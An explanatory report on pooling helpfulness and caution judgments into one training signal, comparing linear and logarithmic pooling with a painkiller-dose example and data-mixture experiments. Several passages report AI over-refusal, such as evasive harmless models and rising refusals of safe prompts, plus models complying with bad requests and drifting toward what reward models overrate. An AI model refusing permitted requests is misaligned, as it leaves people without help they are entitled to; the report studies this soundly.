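# Combining Teachers Who Champion Different Values into One Training Signal

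## Two groups of teachers and one learner

Developers first train a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer people the way the developers want. Much of post-training relies on human judgment. People write good answers, pick the better of two answers, or grade answers on a scale. In this report, a teacher is a person who does this work, or an AI model standing in for one, and the learner is the model being trained.

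Teachers often judge answers by different values. A helpfulness teacher looks mainly at how much an answer does for the person who asked, and a caution teacher mainly at the harm it might do. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how these aims conflicted at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately. Models trained to be helpful tended to go along with bad requests, while models trained to be harmless tended to become evasive, partly because the human judges had rewarded evasion. The paper gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but useless. Developers want both qualities in one model, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states the aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring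 about the world".

The learner can follow only one training signal at a time, so someone has to combine the two groups' judgments into one. A pooling rule is a formula for combining them, and a teacher's weight is the number that sets how much that teacher's judgments count.

### A question about dangerous doses

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous and gives no reason. The user might be a parent whose child has got into the medicine cupboard, a nursing student, or someone thinking of suicide. Answer A states the dangerous amounts and explains what the drug does to the body. Answer B warns that an overdose can do serious damage before the person feels ill, and explains how to reach a poison centre and what to tell them, but doesn't say how much is dangerous. Answer C is a refusal.

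The two teachers would give these answers with the following probabilities (illustrative numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic).

| | A: full | B: careful, partial | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teacher | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Caution teacher | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

A row like this is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which someone or something gives each possible answer to a prompt. B is everybody's second choice, and two ordinary ways of averaging the rows give it quite different probabilities.

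The three answers are close to the ones OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe these as a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a high level and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The middle option is less safe than it sounds, though. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 tasks in matched benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and had an AI grader judge the answers of twenty models. On the ambiguous versions, high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic still often crossed the safety line. Answers crossed it much less often when they first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task. This is why B talks about poison centres instead of giving a vaguer account of toxic doses.

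### From judgments to training

**Written examples.** The teacher writes the answer that the learner should have given. The learner assigns each answer y to a prompt x some probability π(y | x), and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is −log π(y | x) for the answer the teacher wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, it is the same loss that developers use in the first stage of training, except that it skips the words of the prompt. If a teacher writes many answers, and a fraction p(y) of them are of type y, the average loss is

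−Σ p(y) log π(y | x),

which is smallest when π equals p. A learner that imitated the helpfulness teacher perfectly would therefore give A 70% of the time, B 28% and C 2%. It copies the teacher's wavering along with the teacher's preference. The writer need not be human: Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model write the examples with the safety policy in front of it.

**Comparisons.** The teacher sees two answers and picks one. To learn from such choices, developers usually fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,

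P(teacher prefers i to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), so training widens the gap between the answer that the teacher chose and the one that the teacher passed over.

Suppose the helpfulness teacher picks between answers in proportion to the probabilities in the table. It chooses A over B with probability 0.70/0.98, or about 71%, so the fitted gap between their scores is log(0.70/0.28) ≈ 0.92. (All logarithms here are natural.) It chooses A over C about 97% of the time, which gives a gap of log 35 ≈ 3.56. If C gets a score of 0, then B gets 2.64 and A gets 3.56. The caution teacher's scores are the same with A and C swapped.

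Only differences between scores have meaning in this formula. Adding 10 to all of a teacher's scores changes no prediction, so the two teachers may not like B equally even though both have a score of 2.64 for it. The size of a gap is also ambiguous, because it grows as the teacher's choices become more consistent. A teacher who cares a great deal but wavers will get smaller gaps than one who cares little but chooses consistently. Both points matter when adding two teachers' scores together.

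With scores, the teacher grades one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. A developer can train a reward model to predict the grades directly, or convert them into comparisons by pairing a high-graded answer with a lower-graded one. Yuan and colleagues used two automatic graders, one scoring safety and the other helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. Grades can show that both answers were bad, which a forced choice cannot. But teachers may use the scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another would give a 3. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments. Some ask how strongly the teacher prefers the chosen answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then often keep only which answer was preferred.

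A reward model by itself does not answer anyone. The usual next step is reinforcement learning: the learner produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the teacher and the learner drifts towards whatever it happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the learner for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step. The charge is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

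KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The learner then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with β > 0 setting the price of moving away. This problem has exactly one solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.) π* maximizes the objective because the objective equals a constant minus β times KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof along these lines and traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, where it was known before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

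With the helpfulness teacher's scores, a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, and β = 1, the exponentials in the formula are 35, 14 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, which is the teacher's own row. With β = 0.5, the learner gives A 86% of the time and almost never refuses. With β = 2, it gives A, B and C 56%, 35% and 9% of the time. A smaller β therefore makes the learner favor the teacher's preferred answer more strongly. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the learner does too, whatever the answer's reward.

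### Why the direction of KL divergence matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. Between the two teachers it is 2.42 in both directions only because their rows mirror each other. In general, KL(P ‖ Q) averages over the answers that P gives, so it becomes large when P often gives an answer that Q hardly ever gives. Answers that only Q favours affect it much less.

Mixing the work of people who nearly always answer in full with that of people who nearly always refuse might produce a target policy that gives A and C 49.9% each and B 0.2%. Suppose one imperfect learner gives each answer a third of the time, and another gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Measured as KL(target ‖ learner), the even learner is much closer to the target, at 0.39 against 1.61, because the one-sided learner rarely gives C, which the target gives about half the time. Measured as KL(learner ‖ target), the one-sided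 learner is closer, at 0.64 against 1.44, because the even learner gives B a third of the time and the target almost never does. Textbooks call the tendency to favor the even learner mode covering and the tendency to favor the one-sided learner mode seeking.

Lambert shows that the training methods minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Imitation by cross-entropy minimises KL(target ‖ learner), where the target is the teacher's policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(learner ‖ target), where the target is π* above. With a single teacher and a learner flexible enough to match the target exactly, both measures reach zero at the same policy, so the direction doesn't affect where training ends. When two teachers disagree, no policy matches both, so some distance always remains and the direction determines which compromise counts as closest.

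### Three reasons for disagreement

The two rows of probabilities could have come about in quite different ways.

One teacher may be mistaken about a fact. The caution teacher may believe that figures for dangerous doses are hard to find, so that A would give a suicidal reader new information, when a short search would find them. Or the helpfulness teacher may think the drug is much less dangerous than it is. Information would settle either disagreement. A compromise between the two teachers keeps part of the error, so it is better to give less weight to the teacher who tends to be wrong.

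The teachers may also have seen different prompts. Anthropic instructed the workers who supplied its harmlessness judgments to "red team" the model, that is, to write prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. A question about doses in such a conversation deserves a different reply from the same question in a conversation about a nursing exam. Each teacher might be right about the prompts they saw, and they might agree completely if they saw each other's prompts. Pooling their judgments would then combine two correct answers into one doubtful answer, when the learner should keep them separate. The learner can do so only if something in the prompt marks the difference, and surface wording is a poor guide. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an older OpenAI model, fully answered a technically phrased question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information.

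The teachers may also disagree because they value different things. Both know the pharmacology and see the same prompt, but one thinks it worse to leave a frightened parent without a figure, and the other thinks it worse to risk a death. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents such a split among experts with different clinical philosophies who judged the safety of AI answers about mental health. Averaging their ratings does not reconcile these philosophies, and neither would more facts about medicines, so someone has to decide how much each value should count.

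Research on annotation, as this kind of judging is called, draws related distinctions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise that better procedure can remove, caused by inattention, slips and unclear guidelines, from signal worth recording, which comes from the judges' own beliefs and experience. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use three categories: failures to carry out the task, unclear policy wording, and differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each person, they learned a small set of rules that predicts that person's ratings, and they compared these rules with ones learned from safety experts' ratings.

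Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even though their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, a case on which the instructions gave no clear guidance. Groups also differed: when a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot amiably moved the talk to Mount Everest, Millennial raters called the reply unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. Since everyone rated the same conversations, different prompts cannot explain any of this. The remaining categories are harder to separate than the list suggests, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a vague policy usually means choosing between values. They also object to the standard remedy, a majority vote, because it treats all causes of disagreement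 alike.

A developer can follow the logic of that design by showing both teachers the same prompts with the same context, correcting any facts either has wrong, and asking again. Any remaining disagreement is mostly about values or how each teacher reads the instructions. The distinction matters for the choice of rule because a record of past accuracy can help set the weights when the disagreement comes from factual error, but it doesn't show how much a parent's need for information should count against a stranger's safety.

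### Where pooling can happen

Pooling can enter at several points in training, sometimes without anyone choosing a rule.

The developer can combine the teachers in the data by putting both teachers' examples or comparisons into one training set. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained a single reward model on a mix of human comparisons for helpfulness and AI-made comparisons for harmlessness. The relative sizes of the two collections then act as weights, whether or not the developer intended this.

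Values can be combined in the reward. Each value gets its own score, and a formula combines the scores before the reward reaches the learner. Yuan and colleagues multiply the scores, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is.

To combine the teachers in the policy, the developer takes a separate policy for each one, such as the two rows of the table, and combines their probabilities. The developer can do this as the model generates an answer, or use the combined probabilities as a target for a new learner to imitate.

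Developers can also weigh the teachers' values by choosing which teacher gets each prompt, with only that teacher's judgment counting for it. Training with many specialised teachers is already common for skills such as coding and mathematics. Lambert describes recent models whose developers train a set of specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then use them all to teach one final model.

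## Averaging the teachers' probabilities (linear pooling)

The simplest way to combine the two teachers' rows is to average them, answer by answer. If teacher k gives answer y the probability pₖ(y) and has weight wₖ, the linear pool is

p̄(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y),

where the sum runs over the teachers, no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The rule comes from research on combining experts' opinions about facts, so most of its theory concerns forecasts, and some of it transfers badly to behaviour. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) traces the idea back to at least Stone in 1961, and credits McConway with deriving it from axioms in 1981. Genest and Zidek surveyed it and its rivals in 1986, in what Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, call an excellent overview.

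### The conditions that lead to an average

A developer might want a pooling rule to meet two conditions. Unanimity requires that if all the teachers have the same row, the pool has that row too. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the teachers give that event. An event can be one answer or a group of answers, such as "A or B" (some help). The developer can then work out how often the learner will refuse from how often each teacher refuses, without knowing how each divides the rest between A and B.

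When there are more than two possible answers, linear pooling is the only rule that meets both conditions. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) credits this result to McConway and to Wagner. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for continuous quantities.

The argument for three answers is short. Let a be the list of probabilities that the teachers give to A, and b the list for B, so that C gets 1 − a − b. By independence, some function h_A turns a into the pooled probability of A, and likewise for B and C. Pooled probabilities must sum to one:

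h_A(a) + h_B(b) + h_C(1 − a − b) = 1.

By unanimity, an answer that every teacher gives zero probability gets zero in the pool. Setting b to zero therefore leaves h_A(a) + h_C(1 − a) = 1. Putting the list a on B instead, with zero on A, leaves h_B(a) + h_C(1 − a) = 1. So h_A and h_B are the same function, and by the same reasoning so is h_C. Call it h. The sum condition now reads h(a) + h(b) + h(1 − a − b) = 1, but moving all of b onto A gives h(a + b) + h(1 − a − b) = 1. Subtracting one from the other,

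h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b).

A function that adds up like this and always stays between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum of the teachers' probabilities, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one.

The argument fails when there are only two answers, because the sum condition then reduces to h(a) + h(1 − a) = 1, which many other formulas satisfy, including rescaled geometric averages. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the result to every "non-nested" collection of propositions. The simplest nested collection is a single proposition and its negation.

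### Mixing examples computes the average

Linear pooling is also the answer to a question about distance. Which single distribution q lies closest to the teachers, if closeness means a small weighted sum of KL(teacher ‖ q)? The sum splits into two parts:

Σ wₖ KL(pₖ ‖ q) = Σ wₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

The first part measures how much the teachers disagree and doesn't involve q. The second part is zero when q is the linear pool and positive otherwise, so the pool is the closest distribution. Pettigrew proves this, and also proves that swapping the two sides of the divergence gives the geometric average. For the question about painkiller doses, with equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.41 at the linear pool and 1.21 for a learner that copied one teacher.

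Imitation training minimises KL divergence in exactly this direction, so the learner ends up matching the mix of answers in its examples. Suppose both teachers write answers to the same prompt, and a fraction w of the examples come from the helpfulness teacher. The mix is then

w·p_H(y) + (1 − w)·p_C(y),

where p_H and p_C are the two teachers' rows, and this is the linear pool. A developer who puts both groups' written answers into one file and trains on it has therefore chosen linear pooling, with the shares of the data as the weights.

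Safety fine-tuning commonly has this form. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the objective as a single cross-entropy loss over the union of a general dataset and a safety dataset. But the weights don't have to depend on the number of examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a coefficient between 0 and 1 to weight the loss on harmful prompts against the loss on benign ones, so a small dataset can have a large weight.

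The learner's behaviour at a prompt depends on each group's share of the examples for that kind of prompt, which can be far from its share of the whole file. Safety examples mostly answer dangerous prompts and general examples mostly answer ordinary ones, so nearly all the examples relevant to a request for bomb-making instructions are refusals, even if refusals make up only 5% of the file. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports from earlier work that a safety share of about 5% is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. If the two groups had answered the same prompts, the learner would have followed the safety examples roughly 5% of the time. The learner does average the two groups where both have answered the same prompt, or where it can't tell their prompts apart. This is likely to happen with the question about doses.

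### What the average does to the dose question

With equal weights, the learner gives A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. Most of its responses are therefore either full answers or refusals, and it gives B, the answer that both teachers find acceptable, least often.

No choice of weights puts B first. If the helpfulness teacher has weight w, A gets 0.02 + 0.68w and C gets 0.70 − 0.68w, so at least one of them is always above B, which stays at 0.28. Unanimity and eventwise independence together fix B at that value. If both teachers had identical rows with B at 0.28, unanimity would require the pool to give B 0.28, and independence means that changing the other entries cannot change that number. A rule that raises B because it is acceptable to both teachers has to break one of the two conditions, and independence seems like the one to give up. Independence makes sense for pooling forecasters'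 probabilities of rain, but here it discards the information that B is both teachers' second choice.

The average is also a poor compromise for users. A frightened parent gets a refusal in more than a third of conversations, and someone thinking of suicide gets the full figures just as often. A user who asks in five fresh conversations has an 89% chance of getting A at least once, compared with about 10% under the caution teacher's own policy. Giving caution half the weight therefore provides much less than half the protection against persistent users.

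If the developer has the learner always give its most probable answer, the swings disappear. But the learner then always gives A when w is above one half, always gives C when w is below one half, and never gives B. A slight change in the make-up of the data can flip it between A and C.

### Filtering before or after pooling

Suppose the company now forbids A. If the developer pools first and then removes A, B gets 0.28/(0.28 + 0.36), or 0.44. If the developer instead removes A from each teacher's row, rescales the rows and then averages them, B gets 0.61, because the helpfulness teacher gives B a probability of 0.93 and the caution teacher gives it 0.29. The order changes the result, so linear pooling and conditioning do not commute. Pettigrew credits this objection to Dalkey in 1975.

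The order matters for anyone who cleans a dataset. Suppose each teacher has written 1,000 answers in the table's proportions. Deleting the 720 full answers leaves 560 of type B and 720 refusals, which gives the 0.44 result for B. The helpfulness teacher wrote only 300 of the remaining 1,280 answers, so its weight has dropped from 50% to 23%, though nobody chose this. If the developer instead asks the teachers to replace each deleted answer with a permitted one, in the same proportions as their other permitted answers, the weights stay equal and B gets 0.61.

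For forecasts, this objection has a good reply. As Pettigrew notes, the mismatch assumes that the weights are the same before and after the evidence arrives. If we instead multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the observed event, then rescale the weights, both orders give the same result. Experts who gave the event a higher probability gain influence, as they should. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) further supports the linear rule by showing that the order makes no difference if all the experts gave the event the same probability, and that among a broad class of rules only linear ones have this property.

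The reply doesn't apply to the filter, because the company's decision to ban A is not evidence that the caution teacher has better judgment. That teacher gains weight only because it rarely gave the banned answer. Replacing the deleted examples looks like the better procedure, though it takes more work.

### Independence

Suppose a user asks two questions like the one about doses in one conversation, and each teacher answers them independently, giving full answers with the probabilities in the table. If one teacher writes each training conversation from start to finish, the learner's target is an average over whole conversations, which gives two full answers with probability (0.70² + 0.02²)/2, or about 0.25. Averaging the teachers separately on each question would give 0.36², or about 0.13. After a full answer to the first question, the learner gives a full answer to the second 68% of the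 time, and after a refusal only 4% of the time. Unlike the teachers' answers, the learner's second answer depends on its first, because the first is a clue to which teacher's style the rest of the conversation will follow.

Pennock and Wellman give an example in which two experts agree that two events are independent, but the linear pool makes them slightly dependent. One expert gives the events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.6. The pooled probability that both events happen is 0.365. If the events were independent in the pool, it would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575.

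Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that few pooling rules meet the requirement of preserving every independence that the experts agree on. As Pennock and Wellman report the theorem, when there are five or more possible outcomes, such a rule must either copy a single expert or let the relative odds of two outcomes depend on opinions about other outcomes. Pennock and Wellman also consider the requirement too strong, since it covers artificial combinations of events that nobody modelling a problem would care about. *Combining Evidence* (2022) defends linear pooling on different grounds. If experts share a model of how the data arise and differ only in their starting beliefs, and each finds that an observation is no evidence about some hypothesis, then the pool also treats it as no evidence about that hypothesis.

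For a chatbot, the effect may even be welcome within a conversation, because a steady manner is easier to deal with than one that changes at random every turn. It also lets a user who wants full answers keep opening new conversations until one starts with a full answer.

### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by an amount that depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

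For example, suppose two reviewers each estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm, and half of the answers do. Each reviewer has a different clue that is right 80% of the time, and the clues err independently. When both clues point to harm, each reviewer estimates 80%, so the average is also 80%. But harm follows in 94% of these cases, because two independent clues are stronger evidence than one. If both reviewers had the same clue, they would always agree, and the average would be calibrated.

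Krüger replies partly that averaging quantiles (for instance, each forecaster's median), a popular alternative, has a similar defect. It can do better on calibration, but it doesn't preserve full calibration either. For a large family of scoring rules, including squared error and the Brier score (squared error applied to probabilities), the linear pool has the smallest average distance from the individual forecasts. Its score beats the average score of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement. Pettigrew also argues that if experts' coherent probabilities are pooled in any non-linear way, there is a single other aggregate that every expert expects to be more accurate.

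These arguments are strong when the teachers are estimating a fact, such as the chance that a reader of answer A is harmed. They barely apply to the rows of the table. The helpfulness teacher's 0.70 for A isn't a forecast, so it can't be calibrated or accurate. And a policy that is central among the teachers' policies may still be undesirable by both teachers' values.

### Experiments on the share of safety examples

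Developers have varied the mix of data since at least 2023. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) held about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples, training six versions of the model. More safety data brought much better scores on risky prompts, while average helpfulness scores stayed level. False refusals became more frequent. On ordinary prompts they remained very rare, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but they were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". (The paper files this experiment under reinforcement learning, but describes it as fine-tuning the pretrained model on the mixture.)

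*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) worked on a smaller scale, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. Without safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the total, cut harmfulness substantially with no visible loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000, about 9% of the total, the model was too cautious on more than half of 50 safe test prompts, which included "Where can I shoot a photo?"

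Both studies fit the idea that the two collections' shares at each prompt determine how the learner responds to it. Ordinary prompts look nothing like the safety examples, and the learner's responses to them hardly change. Harmless prompts that share words with dangerous ones look similar to the safety examples, and the learner refuses some of them.

Recent experiments show how far refusals can spread beyond the requests a model was trained to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers on a broader set of harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.1%. On XSTest, a standard set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, refusals rose from 2% to 74%.

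Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared three mixtures of 2,400 examples by fine-tuning a version of Llama 3.1 on each. Some were safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with safe replies. The rest were over-refusal examples, which pair prompts that look harmful but aren't with replies that help with the harmless part and warn about any risk. The rates are averages over several benchmarks.

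| Share of safety examples | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 0% | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Going from all safety examples to half lowers safety by about 2 points and over-refusal by nearly 29 points. Going from half to none lowers safety by another 23 points and over-refusal by fewer than 10.

The middle row also gives a rough test of how much the learner averages. If it had simply averaged the two one-sided models at every prompt, it would have given unsafe answers about 15% of the time and refused harmless prompts about 37% of the time. It did much better on both, probably because the two collections contained answers to different prompts, and seeing both taught the learner to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Teachers who disagree about the same prompt give the learner no such distinction to learn,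 so these results are a poor guide to a conflict like the one over painkillers.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. With safety examples alone, going from 600 to 1,800 lowered the unsafe rate on their validation prompts from 2.75% to 0.70% and left over-refusal at around 12%. Adding 1,200 over-refusal examples to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. But the validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On outside benchmarks, the model trained on this equal mixture refused 27.7% of harmless prompts, so a ratio that looks nearly perfect in development may do worse on prompts from other sources.

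What the safety examples contain can matter more than their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every hundred task examples. For Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer was 20% with no safety examples, 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, and 59% with random examples from the BeaverTails dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. When they instead selected BeaverTails examples that had a clear refusal and on which the model's own reply fell short, the rate dropped to 14%. Every mixture with safety examples gave them the same 1% share, but that share puts weight on whatever behavior the examples show, even if it is unsafe.

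The wording of the caution teachers' replies also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that state a refusal with examples that only explain what is wrong with the request. The explanations led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size tried, from 256 to 2,048 examples. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), false refusals fell steadily as the share of safety examples that included reflection on the request rose from none to all, and safety was unaffected.

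*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta, for its next generation of models, added borderline prompts to the combined helpfulness and safety data to help the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Meta also studied how the best mixture depends on the model's size.

In Li and colleagues' over-refusal set, 65% of the replies end with a sentence like "I hope this helps". The model trained on both this set and the safety examples ended 20% of its safe answers to disguised harmful requests the same way, while the model trained on the safety examples alone never did. The model trained on both had carried a careful, partly helpful manner over from harmless prompts to harmful ones. In the painkiller case, this suggests changing the teachers' rows before averaging them. The pooled probability of B can never exceed the higher of the two teachers' probabilities, but it rises if the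 developer asks both teachers to write B more often.

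## Multiplying the teachers' probabilities (logarithmic pooling)

Under the linear pool, an answer stays common as long as one teacher likes it a lot. Multiplying the probabilities instead favours answers that no teacher strongly rejects. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average of the teachers' rows, rescaled to sum to one:

p̃(y) = (1/Z) · Π pₖ(y)^wₖ.

Here Π means the product over the teachers, the weights again sum to one, and Z is the sum of these products over all answers.

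With equal weights, each answer to the painkiller question is scored by the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities. A gets √(0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.118, and so does C, while B gets √(0.28 × 0.28) = 0.28. Dividing each score by their total, 0.517, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23. B, which both teachers ranked second, is now the most probable answer, and it remains so for any helpfulness weight between about 0.26 and 0.74. A learner that always gives its most probable answer would therefore give B across that range, whereas under the linear pool it would switch from C to A at a weight of one half. A learner that samples its answers is still far from cautious. A user who asks in five fresh conversations gets the full figures at least once 73% of the time, compared with 89% under the linear pool.

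### Measuring the distance the other way round

The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(teacher ‖ q). With the two sides swapped, the sum to minimise becomes

Σ wₖ KL(q ‖ pₖ) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) Σ wₖ log pₖ(y).

Taking logarithms in the definition of the pool gives Σ wₖ log pₖ(y) = log p̃(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the second term leaves

Σ wₖ KL(q ‖ pₖ) = KL(q ‖ p̃) − log Z.

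Only the first part depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the logarithmic pool. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.66 at the logarithmic pool, 0.80 at the linear pool and 1.21 for a learner that copies one teacher. In this direction, full answers add a lot to the sum because the caution teacher hardly ever gives them, and refusals add a lot because the helpfulness teacher hardly ever gives those, so minimizing the sum favors B.

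*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same identity for a learner penalised for moving away from several reference models at once. Penalising its distance from a helpful model and from a cautious one is the same as penalising its distance from their logarithmic pool, so a developer can use the pool without having heard of it.

The linear and logarithmic pools can both appear in one objective. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies models that train while observing one another. Each model receives a reward when its answers beat its neighbours' and a KL penalty for moving away from each neighbour's policy. Averaging the comparisons is equivalent to competing against the neighbours' linear pool, because a model's average win rate against its neighbours is its win rate against one picked at random.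 The averaged penalties act like a single penalty for moving away from the neighbours' logarithmic pool.

### Averaging rewards multiplies policies

The most common route to this pool goes through rewards. Suppose each teacher has a reward rₖ, and a developer trains one policy on each reward alone, with the same reference policy and the same β. The formula for KL-penalised training gives

πₖ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( rₖ(y) / β ).

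Raise each of these policies to the power wₖ and multiply them together:

Π πₖ(y)^wₖ ∝ π_ref(y)^(Σ wₖ) · exp( Σ wₖ rₖ(y) / β ).

Since the weights sum to one, the reference policy appears once in the product, and the pool is the policy that the same training would produce from the single reward Σ wₖ rₖ. So a developer who averages two reward scores and then trains with a KL penalty is aiming at the logarithmic pool of the two policies that each reward would produce separately, even though neither policy has been trained.

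In the painkiller example, with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the exponentials of the helpfulness teacher's scores are 35, 14 and 1, and those of the caution teacher's scores are 1, 14 and 35. Averaging the two teachers' scores and then exponentiating gives the square root of each product, or 5.9, 14 and 5.9. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, the same probabilities as before.

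The equivalence lets a developer skip the joint training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, trained a separate model for each objective and multiplied their probabilities as they generated text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone can then change the weights without retraining, but must run several models at once. With versions of Llama 2 trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and equal weights on all three, multiplying gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the models' parameters, which takes less compute. Retraining on the weighted reward still balanced harmlessness against humour better. In another test, which combined a model trained on judgements of which answer was better with one trained on judgements of which was safer, multiplying generally beat averaging the parameters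 and fell slightly short of retraining. Automatic reward models scored all the answers, so the results show that multiplication steers those scores, but are weaker evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

The identity assumes that both policies were trained with the same β. Otherwise, the exponent becomes Σ wₖ rₖ / βₖ, and a caution model trained with half the β gets twice its nominal weight. Vojnović finds the same effect in networks, where each model's reward is weighted by its influence divided by its β.

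Suppose two models each train on their own teacher's scores, pool their policies logarithmically, and use the pool as the reference for another round. Each round multiplies the odds of B over A by about 2.4, so after five rounds the pool gives B 97% of the time. Vojnović proves that models that keep taking their reference from one another end up giving only the answer with the highest weighted reward. In an experiment, three language models, each trained on a different attribute from a human-rated dataset, also ended up at the answer with the highest weighted reward.

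### Filtering and updating in either order

When the company forbade A, the linear pool gave B either 0.44 or 0.61, depending on whether the developer removed A after pooling or before. The logarithmic pool gives the same result both ways. Removing A after pooling leaves B with 0.54/(0.54 + 0.23), or 0.70. Removing it from the teachers' rows first leaves the helpfulness teacher at 0.93 for B and 0.07 for C, and the caution teacher at 0.29 and 0.71. The geometric averages are then 0.516 for B and 0.218 for C, and rescaling them to sum to 1 again gives B 0.70. The results match because the pooled ratio of B to C depends only on the teachers' own ratios of B to C, which removing A doesn't change.

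The property extends to softer changes. Suppose the company wants A to be ten times rarer relative to the other answers. More generally, multiply every teacher's probability for y by some factor ℓ(y) and rescale. The product then becomes

Π ( ℓ(y) pₖ(y) )^wₖ = ℓ(y)^(Σ wₖ) · Π pₖ(y)^wₖ,

and when the weights sum to one, this is what the developer would get by applying ℓ to the pool. Bayes' rule has this form, with ℓ(y) as the probability of the new evidence if y is true, so a panel of experts can pool before the evidence arrives or afterwards. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian, a term that Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit to Madansky in 1964.

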